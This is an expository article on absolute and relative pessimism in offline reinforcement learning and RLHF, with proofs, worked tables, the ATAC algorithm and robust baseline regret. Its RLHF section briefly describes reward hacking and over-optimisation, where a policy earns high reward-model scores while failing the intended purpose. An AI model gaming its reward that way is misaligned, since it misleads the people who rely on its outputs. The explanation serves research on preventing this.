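# Absolute and relative pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and RLHF

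## What do absolute and relative pessimism each maximise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner looks for a rule for choosing actions that will collect as much reward as possible over time. Usually it does this by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, it must find a rule using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes. Hospitals and recommendation services often have to work this way because experiments on patients or users can be unsafe, illegal or expensive. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that most real-life reinforcement learning problems are offline.

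Offline learners usually handle gaps in a fixed dataset through pessimism. They judge each policy by its worst case among the models of the world that fit the data. Absolute pessimism maximises the policy's worst-case total reward, while relative pessimism maximises its worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as the system already in use. The two objectives differ by only one subtracted term, the reference policy's reward, but they can lead to different decisions from the same data.

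### States, actions and value

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$ (a patient's vital signs, say), the decision-maker takes an action $a$ (a dose) and receives a reward $r$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward,

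$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. If no single reward exceeds 1, no policy's value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

Many methods work through the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

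$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q^\pi(s',\pi)\right],$$

where $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the average over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the place it leads to. A learned function that estimates action values goes by the name of critic.

The dataset consists of records $(s, a, r, s')$ collected by a behaviour policy $\mu$, which need not be good or resemble the learned policy. Most of the difficulty of offline reinforcement learning comes from the mismatch between these two policies.

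### Why the best estimate is a bad guide

A simple example has one state and three actions. Jiang and Xie's (2025) survey of the theory, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrates such a case, but the numbers used here are invented. Each action either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0.

| Action | Times tried | True success rate | Observed rate | Lower end of 95% interval |
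|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average differs from its expectation. For $n$ tries, the half-width is $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2n)}$.

A learner that takes the highest observed rate picks action 2, which succeeded in four of its five tries by luck, and loses 0.40 compared with the best action. More data on actions 1 and 3 would not help. A single action as poor as action 2 has only about a 3% chance of looking this good after five tries, but with a hundred such actions, each tried five times, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates favours overestimates, and the largest ones come from rarely tried actions.

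Overestimation gets worse when a task has many steps. A common way to find a good policy is to fit a version of the Bellman equation that takes a maximum over the next action. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, that maximum can land on an action absent from the data, whose estimated value depends on how the estimates were initialised or how a neural network extrapolates. The inflated value then raises the estimates for the states that lead there. A learner free to experiment would try the action and correct the error, but an offline learner can't.

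Pessimism replaces the estimate with the lower end of the interval. In the table that selects action 3, at a loss of 0.05, and the general argument is short. Write $R(a)$ for an action's true mean reward, $R^-(a)$ for the lower end of its interval, $a^*$ for the best action and $\hat a$ for the action with the highest lower end. If every interval contains the truth, then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

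The first step holds because the lower end for $\hat a$ is no higher than its true mean, and the second because no action has a higher lower end than $\hat a$. The resulting bound depends only on the best action. In the example, it is 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12, and the large error on action 2 does not affect it. The argument also works with any other action in place of $a^*$, so even if the best action has little data, the learner can still count on coming close to the best of the well-tried actions.

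### Coverage

The same gain carries over to full decision processes, where it goes by the name of single-policy coverage. Coverage means how well the data represent the situations and actions that a given policy would produce. One common measure is

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

in which $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the (discounted) share of its time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^D(s,a)$ is the share of such pairs in the data. If a policy spends a tenth of its time on something that makes up a thousandth of the data, $C_\pi$ is at least 100.

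Jiang and Xie compare two guarantees for matching a rival policy $\pi'$ using $n$ records. For a method that maximises a point estimate, the bound on the shortfall from $\pi'$ grows with $\sqrt{\max_\pi C_\pi / n}$, so a single badly covered policy anywhere in the class can make it loose. For a pessimistic method, the bound grows with $\sqrt{C_{\pi'}/n}$, so only coverage of the rival matters. The difference is large in a process that branches like a tree, where the largest $C_\pi$ grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever policy collected the data. With two actions per step, twenty steps give about a million separate paths. Yin and colleagues rank the assumptions that theorists make about coverage, from the strongest, which requires the data to include every reachable pair of state and action, to the weakest, which requires only the pairs that one optimal policy would visit.

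More pessimism cannot make up for a badly chosen function class. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) distinguishes this problem from poor coverage. If no function in the class is close to the truth, the learner can confidently fit a wrong one. The error does not show up as uncertainty, so pessimism does not guard against it. Most of the theory therefore assumes realisability, meaning that the class contains the true function.

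### The uncertainty set and the two objectives

Three intervals were enough for three actions. In a process with many states, the counterpart is a set of whole models. A model $M$ specifies all the rewards and transition probabilities, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the value that $\pi$ would have if $M$ were true. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the uncertainty set as

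$$\mathcal{M}_\alpha = \left\{M \in \mathcal{M} : \mathcal{E}_D(M) - \min_{M' \in \mathcal{M}} \mathcal{E}_D(M') \le \alpha\right\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of candidate models, and the misfit $\mathcal{E}_D(M)$ is the negative log-probability of the recorded transitions under $M$ plus a scaled squared error on the recorded rewards. A model is in the set if its misfit exceeds the lowest misfit by at most the radius $\alpha$, so a larger radius means more pessimism. Ignoring rewards, $\alpha = 3$ admits any model under which the recorded transitions are at least about a twentieth as probable as under the best-fitting model.

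Two models fit equally well if they agree wherever there are data, even if they disagree everywhere else. Both stay in the set at any radius, even zero, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. This is how the set represents a gap in the data rather than noise.

The two objectives are now easy to write. Absolute pessimism solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha}\ J_M(\pi),$$

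and relative pessimism solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha}\ \left[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Both read from the inside out. Fix a policy, go through the models in the set, and note the lowest score that the policy gets under any of them; then pick the policy whose lowest score is highest. If the true model is in the set, the lowest score in the absolute case is a floor under the policy's real value. In the relative case it is a floor under its real improvement over the reference. The lower-end rule from the table is the absolute objective in miniature, with a set that contains every combination of success rates inside the three intervals.

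The same $M$ appears in both terms of the relative objective. A model in which every patient is sicker lowers the value of both the new treatment policy and the old one, so much of that effect cancels. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, contrast this with a more traditional test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst-case value is at least the reference's best-case value. That test evaluates the two policies under different models, so when the set of models is wide, the reference can fail even when compared with itself.

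Subtracting the reference policy's return changes which policy is chosen only because the subtraction happens inside the minimum over models. There, $J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ varies from model to model, so it affects which model counts as the worst. For absolute pessimism, the worst model is the one in which $\pi$ has the lowest return. For relative pessimism, it is the one in which $\pi$ falls furthest behind the reference (or beats it by least), and the return of $\pi$ there may still be high. If the learner has a single estimated model $\hat M$, then $J_{\hat M}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ does not depend on $\pi$, so subtracting it lowers every policy's score equally and leaves the maximiser unchanged. The same is true of subtracting any fixed number after taking the minimum.

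The two objectives therefore agree whenever the reference has the same value under every model in the set, so they can disagree only when the reference's value is uncertain. Petrik and colleagues prove one case of this, showing that the relative problem reduces to the absolute one when the rewards and the consequences of the reference's own actions are known exactly. The relative form guarantees a policy no worse than the reference because the bracket is zero at the reference under every model.

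Worst-case regret, which measures the shortfall from the best policy under each model, is easy to confuse with the relative objective. Jiang and Xie note that it is not a special case of the relative objective, because the best policy changes with the model while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed.

### Where the two forms come from

Maximising the worst case over a given set of models is an older problem, known as the robust Markov decision process. Offline reinforcement learning must also build the set from data and show how good the result is. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) worked out the absolute form for general function classes, using sets of value functions instead of models. For each policy $\pi$, the set contains every function $f$ in the class whose estimated violation of the Bellman equation on the data is at most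 a radius $\varepsilon$. The learner then picks the policy with the highest worst-case predicted value at the initial state. Some earlier methods subtracted a separate penalty at every state and action, and these penalties can accumulate into excessive caution. Taking a single worst case at the initial state, over functions that must still approximately satisfy the Bellman equation, limits this accumulation.

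Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "relative pessimism" in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and called the older form "absolute". Their reference is the behaviour policy $\mu$. Their critic estimates how much better the action of $\pi$ is than the recorded action, averaged over the recorded states, and training pushes that estimate down as far as the data permit. A weight $\beta$ on the Bellman error replaces an explicit radius, and a smaller weight allows more pessimism. A year later, Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the idea to models and allowed the reference to be any policy in the learner's class that the learner can query for its actions, even if that policy collected none of the data. Petrik and colleagues had already written down the formula in 2016 as the minimisation of robust baseline regret.

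### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models to give answers that people prefer. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole answer $y$ is the action, and the language model is the policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into four stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which produces a starting model. The second builds a dataset of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer in each pair marked. The third trains a reward model on these comparisons to score answers. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to train the policy towards high scores, usually with a penalty for deviating from the starting model.

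The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the older version, in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and beats another with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$; the score is the logarithm of the strength. Only the difference in scores enters, so adding the same number to every answer's score for a prompt changes no preference probability, which gives preference learning a reason of its own to need a reference. The reward model $\hat r$ is the scoring function that makes the observed choices most probable, that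 is, the maximiser of

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\left(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\right),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the preferred answer of pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other.

This $\hat r$ is a point estimate, and over-optimising it is the same failure as picking action 2 in the table. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example with two actions: one has a slightly higher estimated reward and a much larger uncertainty, and plain RLHF treats the estimates as exact. As training goes on, the policy also produces answers less and less like the ones that people compared. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), reward hacking, where answers score well but fail the real purpose, happens once the policy reaches regions with few labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation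 in 2023. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises them, pushing harder on an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as judged by a stronger "gold-standard" one. The effect appeared under both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which only draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

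## When do the two objectives choose different policies?

Suppose two models fit the data equally well, and a learner must choose among four policies, including the reference policy, R. The values in this table are hypothetical. A policy's regret under a model is the highest value that any of the four policies achieves under that model, minus the policy's own value.

| Policy | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Worst value | Worst gain over R | Largest regret |
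|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 7.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Absolute pessimism picks C, which is worth 4 whichever model is true. Relative pessimism picks B, which beats R by 1.5 under both models. Minimax regret minimizes the largest regret, so it picks D, which is the best policy under model 1 and falls only 2.5 short of the best under model 2.

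C is hard to defend to someone who already runs R. If model 1 is true, switching from R to C loses 2, a third of what R earns. The absolute objective doesn't account for this loss because it compares C's worst case with R's, and R's worst case is under model 2. But someone who needs at least 4 to stay solvent should still pick C, since B might earn only 3.5.

Letting the learner draw its policy by lottery would change the regret choice but not the absolute or relative one. No policy is worth more than 4 under model 2, so any lottery that includes something other than C has a worst case below 4. For the relative objective, if model 1 has a weight of 20% and model 2 a weight of 80%, the average gain over R is 1.5 for B, 1.2 for C and 0.8 for D. No lottery can average more than 1.5, so none can gain more than 1.5 under both models. For regret, a lottery of about 38% B and 62% D has a regret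 of about 1.73 under either model, which is lower than the 2.5 of D alone.

### Shared uncertainty

B and R each earn 4 more under model 1 than under model 2. The relative objective subtracts R's return from B's, so this difference cancels and B scores 1.5 under both models. The absolute objective uses B's worst-case return, which is 3.5 under model 2.

Suppose the value of every policy under model 2 rises by 3, as if the learner had been too pessimistic about something that no policy can influence. The worst values become 5 for R, 6.5 for B, 4 for C and 4.5 for D, so absolute pessimism switches from C to B. The relative choice stays the same because the gains over R do not change.

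Subtracting the reference can also add uncertainty. The value of C is certain, but its gain over R ranges from −2 to 2 because R's value is uncertain. The relative objective therefore favours policies whose values depend on the unknowns in the same way as the reference's.

Petrik and colleagues give an example of cancellation within a decision process. A new policy improves on the old one in a state that the learner understands well, and copies it in a state where the outcome is very uncertain. Depending on that outcome, the new policy returns 11 or −9 and the old one returns 10 or −10, so switching always gains 1. The traditional safety test rejects the switch because the new policy's worst return, −9, is lower than the old policy's best, 10. Absolute pessimism alone would rank the new policy first, since its worst return is −9 and the old policy's is −10.

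In slides for ICML 2022, Cheng and colleagues motivated relative pessimism with the example of a commuter who can take the bus or walk. The bus takes 5 minutes if it is on time and 30 if it is delayed, while walking always takes 30. Both take 30 minutes in the worst case, so absolute pessimism ranks them equally. Relative pessimism compares each option with a baseline, here a coin flip between the two. It rules out walking, which takes 12.5 minutes longer than the coin flip on average when the bus is on time.

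The example is sensitive to small changes in travel time. The bus and the coin flip both have a worst-case gain of zero over the coin flip, so the relative objective allows either. If a delayed bus takes 31 minutes instead of 30, absolute pessimism picks walking because its worst case is one minute shorter. Relative pessimism keeps the coin flip, because choosing either the bus or walking more often loses time under one of the models.

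### When the choices coincide

The two objectives agree when the reference's value is certain, and they cannot be far apart when it varies only a little. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest values of the reference across the set. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\min_M J_M(\pi) - u \;\le\; \min_M\left[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right] \;\le\; \min_M J_M(\pi) - l.$$

The relative score is therefore the absolute score minus a number between $l$ and $u$, so the policy chosen under either objective comes within $u - l$ of the best score under the other. In the four-policy example, $u - l$ is 4. B scores 0.5 less than C on the absolute objective, and C scores 3.5 less than B on the relative one.

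The spread is zero if the reference is the behaviour policy $\mu$, the data are unlimited and the set contains only models that fit them exactly. Such data determine the rewards and transitions for everything $\mu$ does, so every model in the set gives $\mu$ the same value. The models may still give other policies very different values, but both objectives rank those policies in the same order because the objectives differ only by $\mu$'s value. The objectives can therefore choose different policies only if the data are finite, the set is larger than necessary, or the data cover the reference poorly.

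The effect of finite data shows up in a bound by Bhardwaj and colleagues. With a well-chosen radius, their relative method falls short of any rival policy $\pi'$ by at most a constant times

$$\left(\sqrt{C(\pi')} + \sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $|\mathcal{M}|$ the number of candidate models, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ is a refined measure of coverage that compares how large a model's error can be on the states and actions $\pi$ visits with its error on the data. The term for the reference arises from comparing policies with it, and bounds for absolute methods do not have this term. When the reference is $\mu$, its coefficient is 1 and the bound matches that of a closely related absolute method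 up to constant factors. Cheng and colleagues likewise found similar guarantees for the two forms when the degree of pessimism is well tuned. These bounds are upper limits on the shortfall, so a poorly covered reference weakens the guarantee without necessarily making the learned policy worse.

An oversized set of models has a similar effect to scarce data, because a larger radius includes models whose predictions differ even for a well-covered reference policy. Poor coverage is different because more data of the same kind do not fix it. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells, where the learner starts in the middle. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The data come from a policy that always goes left, while the reference policy always goes right.

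In some models in the set, the right end is worthless, so the absolute learner goes left for the sure 0.1. In others it is worth 1 and going left falls 0.9 short of the reference, so the relative learner copies the reference and goes right. In this example the reference happens to be the better policy. If the right end had really been worthless, the same data would have led to the same two choices, and the absolute learner would have done better.

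### Maximin, regret and a fixed baseline

These rules are older than offline reinforcement learning. Absolute pessimism is the maximin rule of decision theory, usually associated with the statistician Abraham Wald. Minimax regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) presents both alongside a third approach, which gives each model a probability and maximises average welfare.

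Almost everyone accepts that a chooser should avoid an option if another does at least as well under every model and better under some. This rules out R, because B beats it under both models. According to Manski, no way of choosing among the remaining options is clearly best. In the example, a learner would pick C if it gave model 1 a probability below 12.5%, B if the probability was between 12.5% and about 31%, and D if it was higher. So each of the three worst-case rules picks an option that some reasonable belief would also support.

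The standard objection to maximin is that it is so pessimistic that it ignores evidence. Savage (1972) discusses an example by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A forecaster watches $n$ tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then names a number $q$ between 0 and 1 as a forecast for the next toss. The fine is $(1-q)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $q^2$ if it lands tails. If the coin is fair, the expected fine is at least 1/4 whatever the forecaster does, and always naming 1/2 keeps it at 1/4 for every coin. A maximin forecaster therefore names 1/2 even after a hundred heads in a row. The minimax-regret forecast uses the tosses, and after 100 of them its expected regret is about 0.002 for every coin, while the constant forecast can have a regret of up to 0.25.

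This objection is weaker against absolute pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, because the learner takes the worst case only over models that fit the data. But a model that barely fits can still determine which policy the learner chooses if every policy does badly under it.

Savage's example shows why subtracting a baseline helps. There are three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, loses 8 if wrong, and may first pay 1 to look at one coin. Whatever the player does, they also pay a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and get a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

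Under maximin, the tax makes the penny case the only one that matters, so the player guesses "penny" without looking. Under minimax regret, the tax and bonus have no effect. The player looks at a randomly chosen coin and guesses the opposite denomination. This guess is wrong a third of the time, so the expected regret is $1 + 8/3$, or about 3.67.

Relative pessimism would make the same choice here if the reference were to guess by flipping a coin, without looking. That reference has an expected regret of 4 in every case, so the inspection strategy guarantees a gain of a third. In general,

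$$J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{regret}_M(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{regret}_M(\pi),$$

so relative pessimism coincides with minimax regret whenever the reference has the same regret under every model. This mirrors the condition under which it coincides with absolute pessimism.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Its choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose we add a fifth policy, E, to the example, worth 0 under model 1 and 7 under model 2. E's largest regret is 12, so minimax regret would never pick it. But E raises the best value under model 2 from 4 to 7, which raises D's largest regret from 2.5 to 5.5. B's stays at 4.5, so the rule now picks B. Savage compares this to a customer telling a butcher that, since there are geese, he will have duck instead of chicken. He answers Chernoff that minimax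 regret is only a rule of thumb, and that nobody he knows of claims it will find the best act.

Relative pessimism with a fixed reference avoids a problem with maximin and another with minimax regret. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies decision rules of this kind through the axioms they satisfy, and TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) gives two axioms that are relevant here. The first is that adding a constant to every option's value under a single model should not change the choice, which maximin violates. The second is that a new option may be chosen but should not change which of the old options is preferred, which minimax regret violates. Relative pessimism satisfies both because the constant cancels when the reference's value is subtracted, and adding an option doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

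The weakness of relative pessimism is that its choice depends on the reference policy. In the original example, it would keep C if C were the reference and D if D were the reference, because in each case no other policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference. A poor or arbitrary reference therefore gives a weak guarantee.

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the objectives cannot be ranked. Maximising value and minimising regret become equivalent once a learner has resolved the uncertainty that matters, which it eventually does if it can experiment. An offline learner cannot experiment, so choosing its objective means choosing what to guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply this to a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic methods are equally good by worst-case regret in offline problems with a single state. On this reading, pessimism may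 still be useful for guaranteeing a minimum value, because the methods were optimistic or pessimistic about value but were judged by regret.

### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues motivate the relative objective with business decisions, where a manager will not deploy a new policy without some assurance that it is no worse than the current one. They assume that the rewards are known but the transitions are not. For each state and action, the true next-state probabilities lie within a known distance of the estimates, and this distance shrinks with more samples. They optimize the relative objective, treating every set of transitions within these limits as a possible model.

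The policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process with a known model. In the paper's example, the baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Each alternative gains 1 under one model and nothing under the other, so no deterministic policy guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, a gain of 0.5 under both models. Absolute pessimism would choose the second alternative, which earns 2 under both models.

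The relative objective is also hard to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. Even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard. For absolute pessimism over the same kind of set, the worst transitions can be found state by state. In the relative problem, the same transitions determine the returns of both the new policy and the baseline, so a change that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's too. The proof encodes Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

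Petrik and colleagues' practical method avoids this by treating the transitions under the baseline's actions as known exactly. The problem then reduces to an absolute one that can be solved efficiently. The method loses the strict guarantee because the true transitions may lie outside the reduced set. They defend it by arguing that data often come from running the baseline, and that errors in its transitions tend to affect both policies alike.

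They tested the shortcut on two simulated problems. The first was a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows that represented customers moving through a website, with a baseline that ignored the rows. They compared the shortcut with other methods, including one that assumed the estimated model was accurate and one that solved the absolute problem but kept the baseline unless the new policy passed the traditional test. Over 40 runs, the shortcut did significantly better than the others when there were few samples. It kept the baseline where the model was poor and departed from it elsewhere. The method that assumed the model was accurate sometimes did much worse than the baseline.

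The second problem was trading energy with a battery. The battery's physics was known, and only price movements were uncertain. The baseline grouped ten price levels into three. High prices were rare in the data, so some states were much more uncertain than others. The shortcut did best in most cases, though the averages cover only five runs.

These experiments support using the baseline selectively, state by state, but they are a weak test of relative against absolute pessimism. The traditional test put the competing absolute method at a further disadvantage, and the winning method was also an absolute solver, with a smaller uncertainty set. In the grid problem, the samples came from a policy that acted at random, so the first argument for the shortcut did not apply, but the shortcut still worked. Petrik and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound for the exact relative solution and the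 absolute method with the test, so the bound does not favor either one, although on some problems the absolute method with the test can do worse by an arbitrarily large margin.

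## Why does the relative form do no worse than its reference, and when does that fail?

The guarantee follows from how the relative objective scores policies. Write

$$s(\pi) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha}\left[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

for the worst-case improvement of $\pi$ over the reference, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy with the highest score. The proof takes three lines.

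1. Under every model, the reference improves on itself by exactly zero, so $s(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0$.
2. The learner could have chosen the reference, so $s(\hat\pi) \ge s(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0$.
3. The true model is in the set, so the real improvement $J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is at least $s(\hat\pi)$, and therefore at least zero.

Petrik and colleagues gave this argument for uncertain transitions, and Bhardwaj and colleagues use it for any class of models. It holds regardless of how much data the learner has, how well the data cover either policy, or how the learner built the set. The learner also doesn't have to find the best policy. Any policy with a score of at least zero does no worse than the reference, and one with a score of −0.1 does at most 0.1 worse.

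The guarantee applies to $J$, which is an average, so a new treatment policy can satisfy it and still be worse than the reference for some kinds of patients. A learner that returns the reference also satisfies the guarantee.

### Why the absolute form has no such anchor

The same steps give a weaker result for absolute pessimism. If $\hat\pi_{\text{abs}}$ is the policy with the highest worst-case value, then

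$$J(\hat\pi_{\text{abs}}) \;\ge\; \min_M J_M(\hat\pi_{\text{abs}}) \;\ge\; \min_M J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The floor is now the reference's worst-case value instead of its real value. In the four-policy example, that floor is only 2, so it still allows the switch from R to C, which loses 2 if model 1 is true.

Under absolute pessimism, the chosen policy can fall short of the reference by as much as the gap between the reference's real value and its worst-case value. Enlarging the uncertainty set can only widen that gap. Under relative pessimism, a larger set can lower the scores of other policies, but the reference's score stays at zero.

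### From models to a critic

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), applies the relative objective without a model of the world. Its reference is the behaviour policy $\mu$. The actor is the policy $\pi$ it trains, and the critic is a function $f(s,a)$ used in place of the unknown action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$.

What connects a critic to an improvement over $\mu$ is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

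$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[Q^\pi(s,\pi) - Q^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ averages over the states and actions that $\mu$ produces, with later steps discounted. At each state, the lemma compares the action $\pi$ would take with the action $\mu$ took, assuming that $\pi$ chooses all later actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average advantage of 0.01 per step adds up to a gain of 1.

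The proof rests on a cancellation. Step $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ in the average, and the next state at step $t$ is the current state at step $t+1$. For any function $g$ of the state, every step after the first therefore cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[g(s) - \gamma g(s')\right] = (1-\gamma)\,g(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state. Now let $g(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi)$, so that $g(s_0) = J(\pi)$. By the Bellman equation, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ equals the reward plus the expected value of $\gamma g(s')$. Substituting this into the lemma's right-hand side leaves $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ minus the average reward under $\mu$, which is $(1-\gamma)J(\mu)$.

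### The critic's loss and the role of β

The learner does not know $Q^\pi$, so Cheng and colleagues choose the critic that minimises

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right]}_{\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f)} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\left(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\right)(s,a)^2\right]}_{\mathcal{E}_\mu(\pi,f)}.$$

The term $\mathcal{T}^\pi f(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s',\pi)]$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $f$ in place of $Q^\pi$. The first part of the loss is the critic's predicted gain over $\mu$, so minimising it favours critics that rate $\pi$ poorly relative to the recorded actions. The second part penalises critics that violate the Bellman equation on the data. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this penalty and allows more pessimism. The actor's score is the first part alone, $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi, f^\pi)$, where $f^\pi$ is the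 critic that minimises the full loss for $\pi$.

A case with one state, one step and unlimited data shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose $\mu$ takes action 1 90% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and action 2 10% of the time, for a reward of 0.6. If the actor moves a share $\delta$ of its choices from action 1 to action 2, its expected reward is $0.1\delta$ higher than $\mu$'s. The critic then lowers its value for action 2 and slightly raises its value for action 1, which reduces the actor's score to about $0.1\delta - 5.6\,\delta^2/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, this score is highest when the actor takes action 2 in 19% of cases. With $\beta = 1$ the share is only about 11%, and with $\beta = 100$ the actor always takes action 2.

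At $\beta = 0$ the rewards have no effect on the critic, which can be any function in its class. Copying $\mu$ still scores zero, because $f(s,\mu)$ and the recorded $f(s,a)$ have the same average whatever $f$ is. If $\pi$ favours some action more than $\mu$ does, a rich enough class contains a critic that gives this action a low value, so $\pi$ scores below zero. The best strategy is then to imitate $\mu$. Cheng and colleagues describe imitation learning as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning.

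### Solving the game in rounds

The theoretical version of ATAC starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round $k$, the critic $f_k$ minimises its loss on the dataset for the current policy $\pi_k$, and then the actor updates. One suitable update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)},$$

which shifts some probability towards the actions that $f_k$ values most, with a small step size $\eta$. After $K$ rounds, the output is a mixture that picks one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

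The steps have to be small because the critic changes in response to the policy. If the actor jumped to the critic's highest-scoring action each round, it could cycle between actions, since the next critic would give that action a lower score. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the update to be "no-regret" in the online-learning sense, meaning that the actor's total score over $K$ rounds falls short of any fixed policy's by at most an amount that grows more slowly than $K$. For the update above, the average shortfall per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

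When the Bellman error is estimated from a finite dataset, the squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ includes noise from random next states, even for a perfect critic. The estimator corrects for this by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves against the same targets.

The practical version uses neural networks and small gradient steps. The critic's learning rate is a thousand times the actor's, so the critic can get close to its worst case before the policy changes much.

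### Improvement for every β

Cheng and colleagues' Proposition 3 adapts the three-line proof to a critic. It assumes that $\mu$ is in the policy class and that the critic class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$. With unlimited data, ATAC's policy is then at least as good as $\mu$ for every $\beta \ge 0$.

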